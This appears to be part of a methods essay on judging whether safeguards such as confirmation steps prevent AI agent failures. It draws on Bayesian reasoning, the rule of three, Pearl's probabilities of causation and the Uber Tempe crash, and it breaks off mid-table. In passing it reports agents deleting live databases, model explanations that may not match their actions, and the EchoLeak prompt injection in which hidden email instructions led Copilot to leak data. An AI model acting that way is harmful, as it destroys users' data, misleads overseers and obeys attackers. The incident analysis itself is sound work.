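Dion's small numbers are easy to over-interpret because the calculation compares the strict claim with only one rival. Five failures in a row discredit the idea that half of unprotected deployments fail, but they are weak evidence against the idea that 90% do. The researcher usually doesn't know the rival's failure rate, q. If she considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability of n failures in a row under the rival is on average 1/(n + 1). Five failures then multiply the odds of the strict claim by 6, which raises its probability from 50% to 86%, and she needs 18 failures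 to reach 95%.

Dion also reports, incorrectly, that a conventional significance test requires even fewer cases. Against a rival of 0.9, for example, he gives 24, but the test needs 29. If each case has a 90% chance of fitting the claim, 24 in a row will fit about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. His figures match those from a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for such short runs.

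A claim that a condition is almost always present can take more cases to test than a claim that it is always present. Dion repeated the exercise for a condition present in 95% of cases rather than all of them. Starting from even odds, five cases were still enough against a rival hypothesis that the condition is present in 50% of cases, but 52 were needed when the rival figure was 90%. He concludes that people who study few cases must choose between making deterministic claims and making probabilistic ones that may need far more cases.

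### One wrong record

A single counterexample refutes a strict claim, but the record of that case may be wrong. An agent may have deleted a table that nobody has opened since, so the company reports no failure. Or an engineer may have added a confirmation prompt that the company's paperwork doesn't mention. Suppose the strict claim is true, so all 60 unprotected deployments failed, and each outcome has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly. Even with records this good, the chance that at least one failure is recorded as a success, leading a researcher to reject a true claim, is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

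In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Hug (2013) measured how far such errors can change a result. Qualitative comparative analysis uses Boolean algebra to find combinations of conditions that always accompany an outcome. Earlier researchers had applied it to 16 countries and found two combinations that led to a generous welfare state. Both included strong unions and a corporatist industrial system, in which unions and employers bargain together with the state. One also included a strong left-wing party, and the other a socially homogeneous population.

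Hug reversed the recorded outcome for one country at a time and reran the analysis. The conclusion changed in 4 of the 16 runs. Misrecording Ireland or Belgium removed one of the routes, because each route depended on one of those countries. Misrecording Japan or New Zealand added a route inconsistent with the original finding. When Hug reversed two outcomes at a time, the conclusion changed in most of the runs. Errors on this scale are realistic, since in a survey he cites, about 10% of respondents were wrong about whether they had changed jobs.

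*The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), by Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz, proposed a test that allows for errors in the records. As Hug explains it, the researcher first estimates the error rate, for instance through reliability tests, and then works out whether errors at that rate could plausibly have produced the counterexamples. If they could, she may keep the claim.

Suppose a second reading of the files suggests an error rate of 5%, and 2 of 60 unprotected deployments appear to have survived. If the strict claim were true, we would expect errors to produce about 3 apparent survivors, and the chance of 2 or more would be 81%. The two survivors are therefore weak evidence against the claim. Seven or more would appear only 3% of the time, and errors at this rate could not plausibly explain the 48 survivors in the invented data.

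However, poor records can also lead researchers to keep a false claim. If 97% of unprotected deployments failed, the strict claim would be false, but the researcher would reject it only after finding seven or more apparent survivors. At the same error rate, that would happen in about 18% of samples, so the researcher would keep the false claim in the other 82%. Braumoeller and Goertz proposed a check on this kind of mistake too. It would also help to estimate the error rate before anyone sees the counterexamples, since afterwards it is tempting to choose a rate high enough to dismiss them as errors.

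The same allowance for error can be added to the Bayesian calculation, where a single survivor would otherwise reduce the probability of the strict claim to zero. If 19 unprotected deployments failed, 1 apparently survived, and 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the record still multiplies the odds for the strict claim by about 14,000 against a rival claim that half of such deployments fail. Against a rival claim that 95% fail, it slightly favours the rival. We therefore can't tell from this record whether all such deployments fail or nearly all do, but the difference hardly matters for most decisions about safeguards.

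Braumoeller and Goertz also wanted researchers to rule out conditions that are only trivially necessary. Hug's example, which he takes from the political scientist David Waldner, is that a student must register for a course to get an A. Registering doesn't explain anyone's grade, because the students who did badly had registered too. Similarly, every AI agent runs on a working computer, whether or not it fails. Researchers therefore need to look at failures as well as successes to tell whether a condition is trivial. The confirmation step isn't trivial in this sense, since 60 of the 100 invented deployments lack it.

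"Trivial" is a poor word for a safeguard, though, because a safeguard that everyone uses may still be indispensable. Suppose that every company confines its agents to a sealed environment. The records would then include no agent without one, so nobody could learn from them whether the sealed environment is necessary. Removing it might still be disastrous, just as removing the oxygen would be in Dion's example of elections.

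### Which cases count

So far, protected deployments that went well have not counted as evidence when the researcher starts from unprotected cases. In *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, Seawright (2002) argued that every case in a carefully defined population helps to test the claim, so none should be left out. He reanalysed two well-known studies and found that sampling from all the cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only cases in which the outcome occurred.

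The political scientist Kevin Clarke objected using a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe fits the second statement, so it seems to support the first, although it is hard to believe that anyone could learn about ravens by looking at shoes. In the claim that unprotected deployments always fail, unprotected deployments correspond to ravens and failing corresponds to being black. A protected deployment that runs smoothly therefore corresponds to a white shoe, and Seawright would count it as evidence for the claim.

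Bayesians usually reply that the shoe supports the claim very little, if at all, because a person is about as likely to see a white shoe whether or not all ravens are black. The same reasoning applies to the invented data. Suppose that 60% of companies don't use the confirmation step whether or not the strict claim is true, and that protected deployments fail equally often either way. A protected case is then equally likely under both hypotheses and doesn't change the odds, while an unprotected failure multiplies them by 5.

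Seawright argued that earlier writers had started from the assumption that the overall share of cases with the condition, or with the outcome, is the same under both hypotheses, and that this assumption is not generally appropriate. Clarke answered that Seawright's own method relied on an assumption no Bayesian would be willing to make.

The odds depend heavily on those shares. In the invented data, 48% of all deployments are unprotected survivors. If the strict claim were true, there would be none, so the other three cells of the table would have to absorb that 48%. If they absorb it in proportion to their size, each becomes 1.92 times as probable, and every case except a counterexample multiplies the odds by 1.92, even a protected deployment where nothing happened. The 39 uneventful protected deployments would then raise the odds by a factor of more than a hundred billion, even if nobody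 had looked at any deployment without the step.

That result depends on how the 48% was spread, which implicitly assumes that only 23% of companies would go without the step if the strict claim were true, compared with 60% if it were false. This difference could arise if companies soon noticed that unprotected agents always fail and installed the step in response. But if they chose their safeguards before anyone knew how the agents would behave, the truth of the claim could not have influenced their choice. Clarke's argument seems stronger in that situation, which is probably common with new AI systems, and the researcher should focus on finding unprotected cases.

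Braumoeller and Goertz (2002), in their rejoinder *Watching Your Posterior*, accepted that Seawright had made a fundamental criticism of Dion's procedure and their own. Seawright replied to them and to Clarke in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2002) and called for continued discussion of the question.

His proviso about defining the population carefully matters whichever side is right. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, proposed that cases without the outcome should count only if the outcome was possible. Suppose that 30 of the 48 unprotected survivors had let their agents read data but not change it, so those agents could not have deleted anything. Leaving these cases out raises the failure rate from 20% to 40% among those without the step, though the remaining 18 survivors still refute the strict claim. *Negative Case Selection*, an appendix to a later study, notes that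 the principle suits Boolean analysis better than probabilistic theories. The principle is also open to abuse, because people could save any claim if they were allowed to declare awkward cases "impossible" after seeing them.

### A clean record with the safeguard

No finite number of successes can establish strict sufficiency, but a run of them can put a limit on how often protected cases fail. Suppose that each one fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, the clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The highest value of p that avoids this satisfies

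(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So np is about 3, and the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and they call the limit a 95% upper confidence bound. For 30 clean cases, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. For 300, the exact bound is 0.99% and the rule gives 1%.

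In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate of 9%.

If all 40 protected deployments in the invented data had gone well, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 7.2%. A company that tolerates failure in at most 5% of deployments would need 59 clean cases. A clean record also doesn't show how much the safeguard contributes. If only 1% of deployments fail without any safeguard, 30 unprotected deployments in a row will all go well 74% of the time.

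The rule also applies in reverse to a run of failures. After five failures in five unprotected deployments, the exact 95% lower bound on the failure rate is 55%, and after 28 failures in 28 it is 90%. So the five cases that gave the strict claim a 97% probability against a rival failure rate of 0.5 are also compatible with more than four in ten unprotected deployments not failing.

The textbook *Statistics for Business* states that the rule applies only if the cases are independent and the probability of failure stays constant. AI deployments can easily violate both conditions. Suppose that 300 clean runs come from 10 companies, 30 from each, and that all the runs at a given company succeed or fail together because they share settings. The researcher then has 10 independent cases rather than 300, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

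The probability of failure can change when a developer updates the model, a company gives its agent harder tasks, or an attacker finds a way around the safeguard. If 270 of the 300 runs took place before an update, and nobody knows whether they are still relevant, only the last 30 support a bound for the new model, and that bound is back up to 9.5%. Undetected failures also weaken the evidence. If operators notice only half of all failures, 300 runs with no recorded failures give a bound of about 2%.

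Even when its conditions hold, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, or 12 times the old rate. The paper then assumes that, before seeing these patients, a doctor expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the doctor's 95% bound is 0.11%.

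That is about a sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three, because of the doctor's earlier beliefs. Winkler and colleagues also show that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give very different results when nothing has gone wrong yet. After 10 clean cases, the upper bound could be close to zero or as high as 24%, depending on which assumption the analyst picks. They recommend using everything known about the risk. This is sensible when a long record exists for something similar, as with the old contrast agent. For a new safeguard on a new model, people may disagree about which earlier systems are similar enough, and the result will depend more on that choice than on the clean record.

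Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious figure for one risk can make another look too small. After about 13,000 correct negative results, a screening test for rare metabolic disorders gave its first positive, for one author's newborn daughter. When they used the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% they calculated with their best estimate of that rate.

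An operator could make the same mistake with a monitor that raises an alarm when an AI agent tries to do something forbidden. Suppose the monitor catches every real attempt, 1 run in 10,000 includes such an attempt, and the monitor has raised no false alarms in 300 harmless runs. If the operator takes the upper bound of 1% as the false-alarm rate, they will calculate that the first alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If the actual rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 50%.

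Upper bounds on risk become more pessimistic when they are combined, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose that 30 protected deployments have had no deletions, no leaks and no unauthorised payments. The upper bound on the risk of each type of failure is 9.5%, and adding the three gives 28.5%. But the same 30 deployments had no failure of any type, so the upper bound on the risk of at least one of the three is also 9.5%.

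### Safeguards that come in degrees

Many safeguards vary by degree. A company might have people review 10% of its agent's risky actions, or 50%, or all of them. Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA), an approach to data analysis based on the logic of necessity (Dul, 2018), deals with such graded variables. A typical NCA claim is that a certain level of the condition is necessary for a certain level of the outcome.

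The analyst plots each company as a point, with the share of actions reviewed along the bottom and the share of tasks completed without a failure up the side. If review is necessary for high reliability, the upper left corner will be empty, because no company will combine little review with high reliability. The analyst draws a ceiling line along the edge of the empty area. *NCA's statistics*, a chapter on the method, writes the model as

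y = f(x) − ε,

where f(x) is the height of the ceiling at review level x, and ε, which is never negative, is how far a company falls below it. A company can fall well below the ceiling for any number of reasons, so review may be necessary for high reliability without being sufficient.

Suppose the ceiling rises in a straight line from 60% reliability with no review to 100% reliability with half of all actions reviewed. A company that wants 80% reliability needs to review at least 25% of actions, and one that wants 90% needs to review at least 37.5%. If both scales run from 0 to 100%, the empty triangle above the line covers 10% of the plot, and analysts report this share as the effect size. Sorting the companies into "reviewed" and "not reviewed" would hide these thresholds.

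The model assumes that both variables have a minimum and a maximum, and that the analyst has measured them without error. The second assumption is hard to meet, for the reasons Hug gives. One company that overstates its reliability can put a point in the empty corner and lift the ceiling, which lowers the apparent requirement for everyone else. A corner can also be empty because the sample includes few companies with little review.

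Analysts check whether an empty corner is due to chance by shuffling the review levels among the companies many times and counting how often an equally large gap appears. If it rarely does, chance alone is a poor explanation, but an ordinary tendency for reliability to rise with review could also leave that corner empty. Critics have challenged the method in print at least twice. Dul's article replies to one comment, and a second reply, *Necessary Condition Analysis* (2019), covers false positives, statistical power and reading too much into test results. Careful companies may also review more, and NCA can't correct for that.

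## How can one tell what the safeguard would have changed in a single failure?

Each case has only one outcome, however many cases a researcher collects. If an agent without a confirmation step deleted live data, nobody can rerun the same events with the step in place.

Investigators can still estimate the probability that the step would have saved the database. Records of many similar cases show how often the safeguard prevents the failure, which gives a starting probability for a single case. Evidence from the case itself, such as the agent's logs, can then raise or lower that probability.

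### Two probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities for this purpose in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first presented in 2000, worked out how much data can reveal about them. If the cause is the missing safeguard and the effect is the failure, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

PN = P(no failure if the safeguard had been present | safeguard absent, failure)

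PS = P(failure if the safeguard had been absent | safeguard present, no failure).

The names "probability of necessity" (PN) and "probability of sufficiency" (PS) are confusing here because they refer to the safeguard's absence. PN is the probability that the absence was necessary for the failure, so a high PN means that the safeguard would probably have averted it. PS is the probability that removing the safeguard would have caused a failure in a case that had it and went well, so a high PS means that such cases probably needed the safeguard.

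If a lottery decided which companies got the confirmation step, the table of 100 invented deployments limits the range of both probabilities, though it gives neither directly. The two groups would then differ only by chance, so each group's failure rate would be roughly what the other's would have been if the lottery had gone the other way.

Of the 60 unprotected deployments, 12 failed. With the step, the 60 would have failed at the protected rate of 2.5%, or 1.5 failures on average. Even if all of these were among the 12, the step would have averted the other 10.5, so PN is at least 10.5/12, or 87.5%. It could be as high as 100%, because the 1.5 failures might instead have occurred at companies that had no failure without the step.

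Of the 40 protected deployments, 39 went well. Without the step, 8 of the 40 would have failed, at the unprotected rate of 20%. The deployment that failed despite the step may or may not be one of these 8. So 7 or 8 of the 39 successes depended on the step, and PS is between 17.9% and 20.5%.

In general, if f₀ is the failure rate without the safeguard and f₁ is the lower rate with it, the bounds are

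(f₀ − f₁)/f₀ ≤ PN ≤ min(f₀, 1 − f₁)/f₀

(f₀ − f₁)/(1 − f₁) ≤ PS ≤ min(f₀, 1 − f₁)/(1 − f₁).

Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these ranges without further assumptions or data.

The same table therefore strongly supports "it would have prevented this" but only weakly supports "it is needed", so two companies may disagree about how much the step matters and both be right. If a company lost its data without the step, the probability that the step would have prevented the loss is at least 87.5%. A company that has the step and has had no trouble would probably have had no trouble without it either.

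The gap between PN and PS widens as failures become rarer. If both failure rates were a hundred times lower, at 0.2% and 0.025%, PN would still be at least 87.5%, because its lower bound depends only on the ratio between the rates. PS, however, would be at most about 0.2%. Many AI failures that people worry about are rare in any one deployment. After such a failure, investigators can be nearly certain that a safeguard would have prevented it, even though almost nobody who uses the safeguard would have been harmed without it.

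PS is the relevant figure for a company that has the step, has never had a failure and wants to drop the step. Tian and Pearl describe a patient in a similar position, who has survived so far without a drug and is considering taking it. They point out that he can't simply use the average death rate of people on the drug, since his survival without it is evidence about how he would react to it.

### What the assumptions contribute

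Monotonicity is the assumption that the safeguard never causes a failure. Sorting the deployments by how each would end with and without the safeguard shows what this assumption adds. The table shows the two most extreme mixtures of these groups that fit the invented data.

| | If the step sometimes causes failure | If the step never causes failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with or without the step | 0% | 2.5% |
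| Fails only without the step | 20% | 17.5% |
| Fails only with the step | 2.5% | 0% |
| Never fails | 77.5% | 80% |
| PN | 100% | 87.5% |
| PS | 20.5% | 17.9% |

Under monotonicity, which means the safeguard never causes a failure, PN is exactly 87.5% and PS exactly 17.9%, the lowest values in their ranges. PN is lower than it would be if the safeguard sometimes caused failures, because the companies that fail with the safeguard would also have failed without it. Some of the 12 unprotected failures must therefore be ones the safeguard would not have prevented.

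In the invented data, assuming monotonicity makes little difference because protected deployments hardly ever fail. It matters much more for a weaker safeguard. If a safeguard lowers the failure rate only from 20% to 15%, PN is 25% under monotonicity but could be anywhere from 25% to 100% without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubled risk before they accept that an exposure probably caused an injury. If the groups are comparable, a doubled risk guarantees a PN of at least 50%, but a smaller increase shows that PN is below 50% only if monotonicity also holds.

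A confirmation step could violate the monotonicity assumption. An employee who used to watch the agent closely might stop once the prompts are introduced, and then approve a deletion they would otherwise have noticed in time. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), which develops ways to estimate PN and PS precisely, warns that monotonicity may not hold in practice.

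The bounds also require exact failure rates, but the protected rate is an estimate based on one failure in 40. That result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of 11%, which would lower the lower bound on PN from 87.5% to 45%.

The lottery assumption matters most. If companies chose whether to have the step, the table alone puts no limits on PN or PS. All 12 unprotected failures might have happened at careless companies whose staff would have approved any deletion, in which case PN would be zero.

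An experiment can restore some of the lost information, and Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. Of 2,000 patients, half chose to take the drug, and 2 of them died, compared with 28 of those who didn't take it. In a separate randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. From the trial alone, and assuming monotonicity, there was only a 12.5% chance that a user who died would have lived without the drug. But at the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of the 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both of the users who died would have lived without it. PN is therefore 100%, which neither study could have shown alone.

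More detail about a case can also make the estimate fit it better. Suppose half of the agents in each group can only read data, and none of those agents failed. Among the agents that can delete data, 12 of 30 failed without the step and 1 of 20 failed with it. PS is then zero for a protected agent that can only read, and between 37% and 42% for one that can delete and has not failed. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed that such measurements can also narrow the bounds for the whole population. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected.

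### Evidence from inside the case

An investigator needs evidence from the case itself to determine whether this company's employee would have read the prompt, because she can't infer that from statistics on other companies. Social scientists call the systematic use of such evidence "process tracing". The researcher works out what traces the events would have left if each explanation were true, then checks which of those traces exist.

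The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of an explanation by how much one learns when it passes or fails. A straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence either way. A true explanation must pass a hoop test, so failing one is very damaging, but passing proves little. A smoking gun is strong evidence for the explanation if found, but its absence means little. Passing or failing a doubly decisive test settles whether the explanation is true.

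All four can be used in the Bayesian calculation for a run of failures, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. The table applies them to one of the 12 unprotected failures, using invented probabilities.

| Test | Entry in the logs | Probability if the step would have prevented the deletion | Probability if it would not | Factor if found | Factor if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
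| Straw in the wind | The user had told the agent to be careful with live data | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | The agent used a delete command that the step would have covered | 99.9% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.003 |
| Smoking gun | The user typed "stop" while the deletion was running | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | The agent asked for permission but didn't wait, and the user then answered "no" rather than "yes" | 98% | 2% | 49 | 0.02 |

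The lower bound on PN gives a starting probability of 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1, that the step would have prevented the deletion. The user's general warning raises the probability from 87.5% to 91%. If the agent deleted the data through a route that the step doesn't cover, the probability drops to about 2%. It stays above zero because the logs could be wrong. A "stop" typed too late raises the probability to 99.3%, whereas finding no such message lowers it only to 85%. The last test uses the user's answer to the same question they would have been asked in a confirmation prompt, so it comes close to observing the counterfactual. A "no" raises the probability to 99.7%, and a "yes" lowers it to 12.5%.

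Real investigators would have to guess most of these percentages, so the results are only as good as their judgement. They also can't simply multiply the factors, because a user who types "stop" would probably also answer "no". Multiplying 20 by 49 would count the user's attentiveness twice.

An agent's own account of its behaviour is usually only weak evidence. The headline of Crane's post about PocketOS says that the agent "confessed in writing", but a model can produce a fluent explanation after the event whether or not it describes what led to the deletion. The record of commands that the agent sent is much better evidence.

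### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

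Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before braking because Uber had built in a delay over concerns about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

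The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated what the braking would have done, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on video of the crash. With no reaction from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other 3, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

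PN can be put at 85% only if the 20 variations were equally likely and the simulation was accurate. The variations reflect only uncertainty about how the woman walked. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she moved in a straight line at a constant speed. The company also had an interest in a good result. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or reduce collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at about that speed when the simulated brakes came on. The NTSB also says that the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with simulated impacts below 10 mph.

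The NTSB cautiously concluded that a standard Volvo "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. It relied on both the simulation and a test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles. Thatcham had recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Because real sensors had to detect a real object, the test checked some of the simulation's assumptions.

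However, both tests concern a standard Volvo, not Uber's modified car with the Volvo braking left on. Uber and Volvo regarded Uber's driving system and Volvo's braking system as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes. The safeguard that might have saved the woman was therefore the Volvo braking plus this engineering work, or a decision not to test the car on public roads until the work was done.

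Uber ran its own simulation with its driving software from September 2018. The software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed the software after the crash to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk and to remember an object's earlier positions. Engineers who have fixed the faults behind a known crash would expect the new version to pass a replay of it, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

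The inquiry also used evidence from inside the case. The employee told investigators that she had been interacting with a tablet that displayed the route and let her log unusual events. If she had been, the tablet's data should have contained a trace of it, but they showed no alerts or entries in the moments before the crash, so her explanation failed a hoop test. Records from a streaming service showed that her phone had been playing a television show, and a camera in the car had filmed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. A simpler tablet would therefore probably have changed nothing, whereas an alarm that sounds when a driver looks away might have helped. The NTSB calculated from braking tests and sight lines that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, and concluded that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash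 or soften the impact.

This case also shows the contrast between PN and PS. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If most of those trips were in autonomous mode, the Volvo braking was off on tens of thousands of trips without a death. The braking would probably have prevented the one death that did occur, even though it was almost never needed.

### Hindsight and explanation

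Everyone who ran these simulations knew how the evening had ended, and that knowledge affects people's judgement. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey later found that people judge identical decisions differently depending on how they turn out. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) used both lines of research to criticise accident investigations, according to Psych Safety's summary of the same title.

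Hindsight can make a missing safeguard look more effective than it would have been. Someone who knows that the agent was about to destroy the database will imagine an employee who reads the prompt with that danger in mind, but the real employee would have seen just another routine prompt. The same problem affects the judgements in the survey of 52 AI incidents.

Hindsight can bias even a simulation. In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost engine power after taking off from New York's LaGuardia airport, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. According to Psych Safety's *Local Rationality*, simulated returns to LaGuardia succeeded until the investigators added a realistic 35-second delay for the decision, after which the plane crashed. Likewise, a simulation of a confirmation step needs people who are as busy and as used to clicking "yes" as the real staff were. Investigators could also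 give reviewers the logs up to the moment before the deletion, mixed with logs from uneventful days, and ask which actions they would approve.

A deeper objection is that even a true counterfactual doesn't explain an accident. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, quotes investigators' finding that an aircraft could have escaped a dangerous wind if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set a particular thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. In his view, stressing what the crew did not do "explains nothing about what actually happened, or why". This emphasis also turns a confused situation into a series of simple choices that people seem to have got wrong, when the people involved may not have seen any choice.

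Woods and Cook make a related point in *Perspectives on Human Error* with a case from 1796. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant because their observations didn't match. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the case and identified systematic factors that made such observations imprecise. Maskelyne had stopped looking for causes once he blamed his assistant. An investigator who writes "no confirmation step" and closes the file may be making the same mistake by settling on a missing safeguard as the cause.

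The objection is right that a counterfactual doesn't explain a failure. Knowing that a confirmation step would have saved a database doesn't tell us why the agent tried to delete it, or why the company gave the agent a token that allowed it to. But someone deciding whether to install the step needs to know what would change the outcome, and a counterfactual can answer that. Dekker himself accepts that counterfactual reasoning may help in finding countermeasures. In some methods of accident analysis, investigators rely on it throughout, asking of each event whether the next would still have happened without it.

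Dekker's questions also make the counterfactual more accurate, because an investigator who doesn't know why a safeguard was missing can't say with much confidence what it would have done. Uber had a technical reason for running its cars without the Volvo braking, so it could not have added the safeguard just by switching the braking on. If a company has no confirmation step because its staff found the prompts unbearable, they might have approved the deletion without reading the prompt.

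### Records of AI agents

The Tempe inquiry went as far as it did because Uber gave the NTSB detailed data from the car. Investigators of AI agents often have much less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that public incident databases leave out most of what an investigator needs, and recommends three groups of records.

Activity logs contain a timed record of everything that went into and came out of the agent: the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, web pages and emails the agent read, its written reasoning, and its actions. They should also include logs from filters and other software around the model, so an investigator can see which component did what. System documentation covers the exact version of the model, how its developer trained it, and what changed in recent updates. Tool records describe what each tool allowed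 the agent to do, how the agent obtained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the incident.

The tool records provide the hoop test for a claim about a missing confirmation step, because they show whether the agent used a command that the step would have covered. The activity logs help to show whether a refusal would have stopped the agent or whether it would have tried another route. An investigator would also want to know how the same employees had answered earlier prompts. If they had approved each of the last 200 within a second, one more prompt would probably not have saved the database.

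Rerunning the incident with and without the safeguard requires still more information. Ezell and colleagues list the model version, the surrounding software, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. They recommend that incident reports include the less sensitive details, and that developers keep the rest for investigators who ask. For serious incidents, they suggest giving investigators secure access to the model itself. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, so investigators need to check it against the other logs.

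One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. This matters when judging a safeguard because clearly labelling outside text as untrusted might prevent the first failure but do little to prevent the second.

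Detailed logs are also private and expensive to store. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar default period, with longer storage for incidents that need investigating and for risky work by agents, such as handling money. The extension for risky work is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how the case ended. Estimating PS requires detailed evidence about uneventful cases, which would disappear within weeks if developers kept logs longer only when something went wrong.

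## What does a near miss show?

In most of the 39 protected deployments that went well, the agent may never have tried to delete anything it shouldn't have. But at some of these companies, it may have asked to delete the live database, and an employee may have read the prompt and clicked "no". This would be a near miss, a case in which events moved towards a failure that did not occur. A near miss seems to be direct evidence that the company needed the safeguard, which an uneventful deployment can't provide. The strength of that evidence depends on what stopped the failure.

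### Safeguards, other barriers and luck

Sometimes a safeguard works as its designers intended, as when the employee refuses the deletion. Sometimes something that wasn't set up as a safeguard stops the failure. For instance, an engineer whom nobody had assigned to watch the agent's log might see the command there and cancel it. And sometimes the company is just lucky, perhaps because the agent misspelled the database's name.

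A commentary in Apolitical describes a near miss at the Crown Prosecution Service in England. Its formal submissions in an extradition case cited two legal authorities that did not exist, possibly because someone had used generative AI. The error passed from one document to another and went unnoticed at an early stage of the case, but was found before the main hearing. According to the commentary, the earlier stages were not designed to catch this kind of error. The service reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. That review could show whether the lawyer had repeated the mistake, but not whether a similar mistake by a colleague would be caught.

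Luck can also hide a safeguard's failure. If an employee approves the deletion and the data survives only because the agent made a spelling mistake, the deployment still counts as one of the 39 protected successes, even though the confirmation step failed the only time it was needed.

A near miss in which a designed safeguard stops the failure is the best evidence a single case can give that the safeguard was necessary in that case. Investigators know what the safeguard did and have to estimate only what would have happened without it. This is often easier than estimating, after a failure, what a missing safeguard would have done, because in the near miss the agent had already chosen its command.

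A near miss shows that a safeguard was necessary only if the action would have led to a failure had the safeguard let it through, and no later barrier would have stopped it. An employee might refuse to let an AI agent delete an old copy that nobody needed, or run a command that would have failed anyway because the agent's token didn't allow it. Neither refusal would have prevented a failure.

Suppose that employees refused a deletion at 12 of the 39 companies. By the earlier calculation, which assumed a lottery, only 7 or 8 of the 39 would have failed without the step, so at least 4 of the 12 companies with a refusal would have been fine anyway. Counting every refusal as a prevented failure would therefore overstate the step's effect. Counting refusals can also understate it, because an agent that knows it must ask might avoid risky commands, leaving no near miss to record.

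### Event trees

Engineers can use an event tree to estimate how close a near miss came to failure. The tree starts from an initiating event, such as an agent ordering a deletion that nobody wants, and splits at each barrier according to whether the barrier holds. Suppose that only permanent data loss counts as a failure, so that the tree can include three barriers. In this example, the agent's limited token blocks 80% of unwanted deletions. Employees refuse 90% of those that get past the token. Staff notice 95% of completed deletions in time to undo them.

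| What happens after the order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The token blocks it | 0.8 | 80% |
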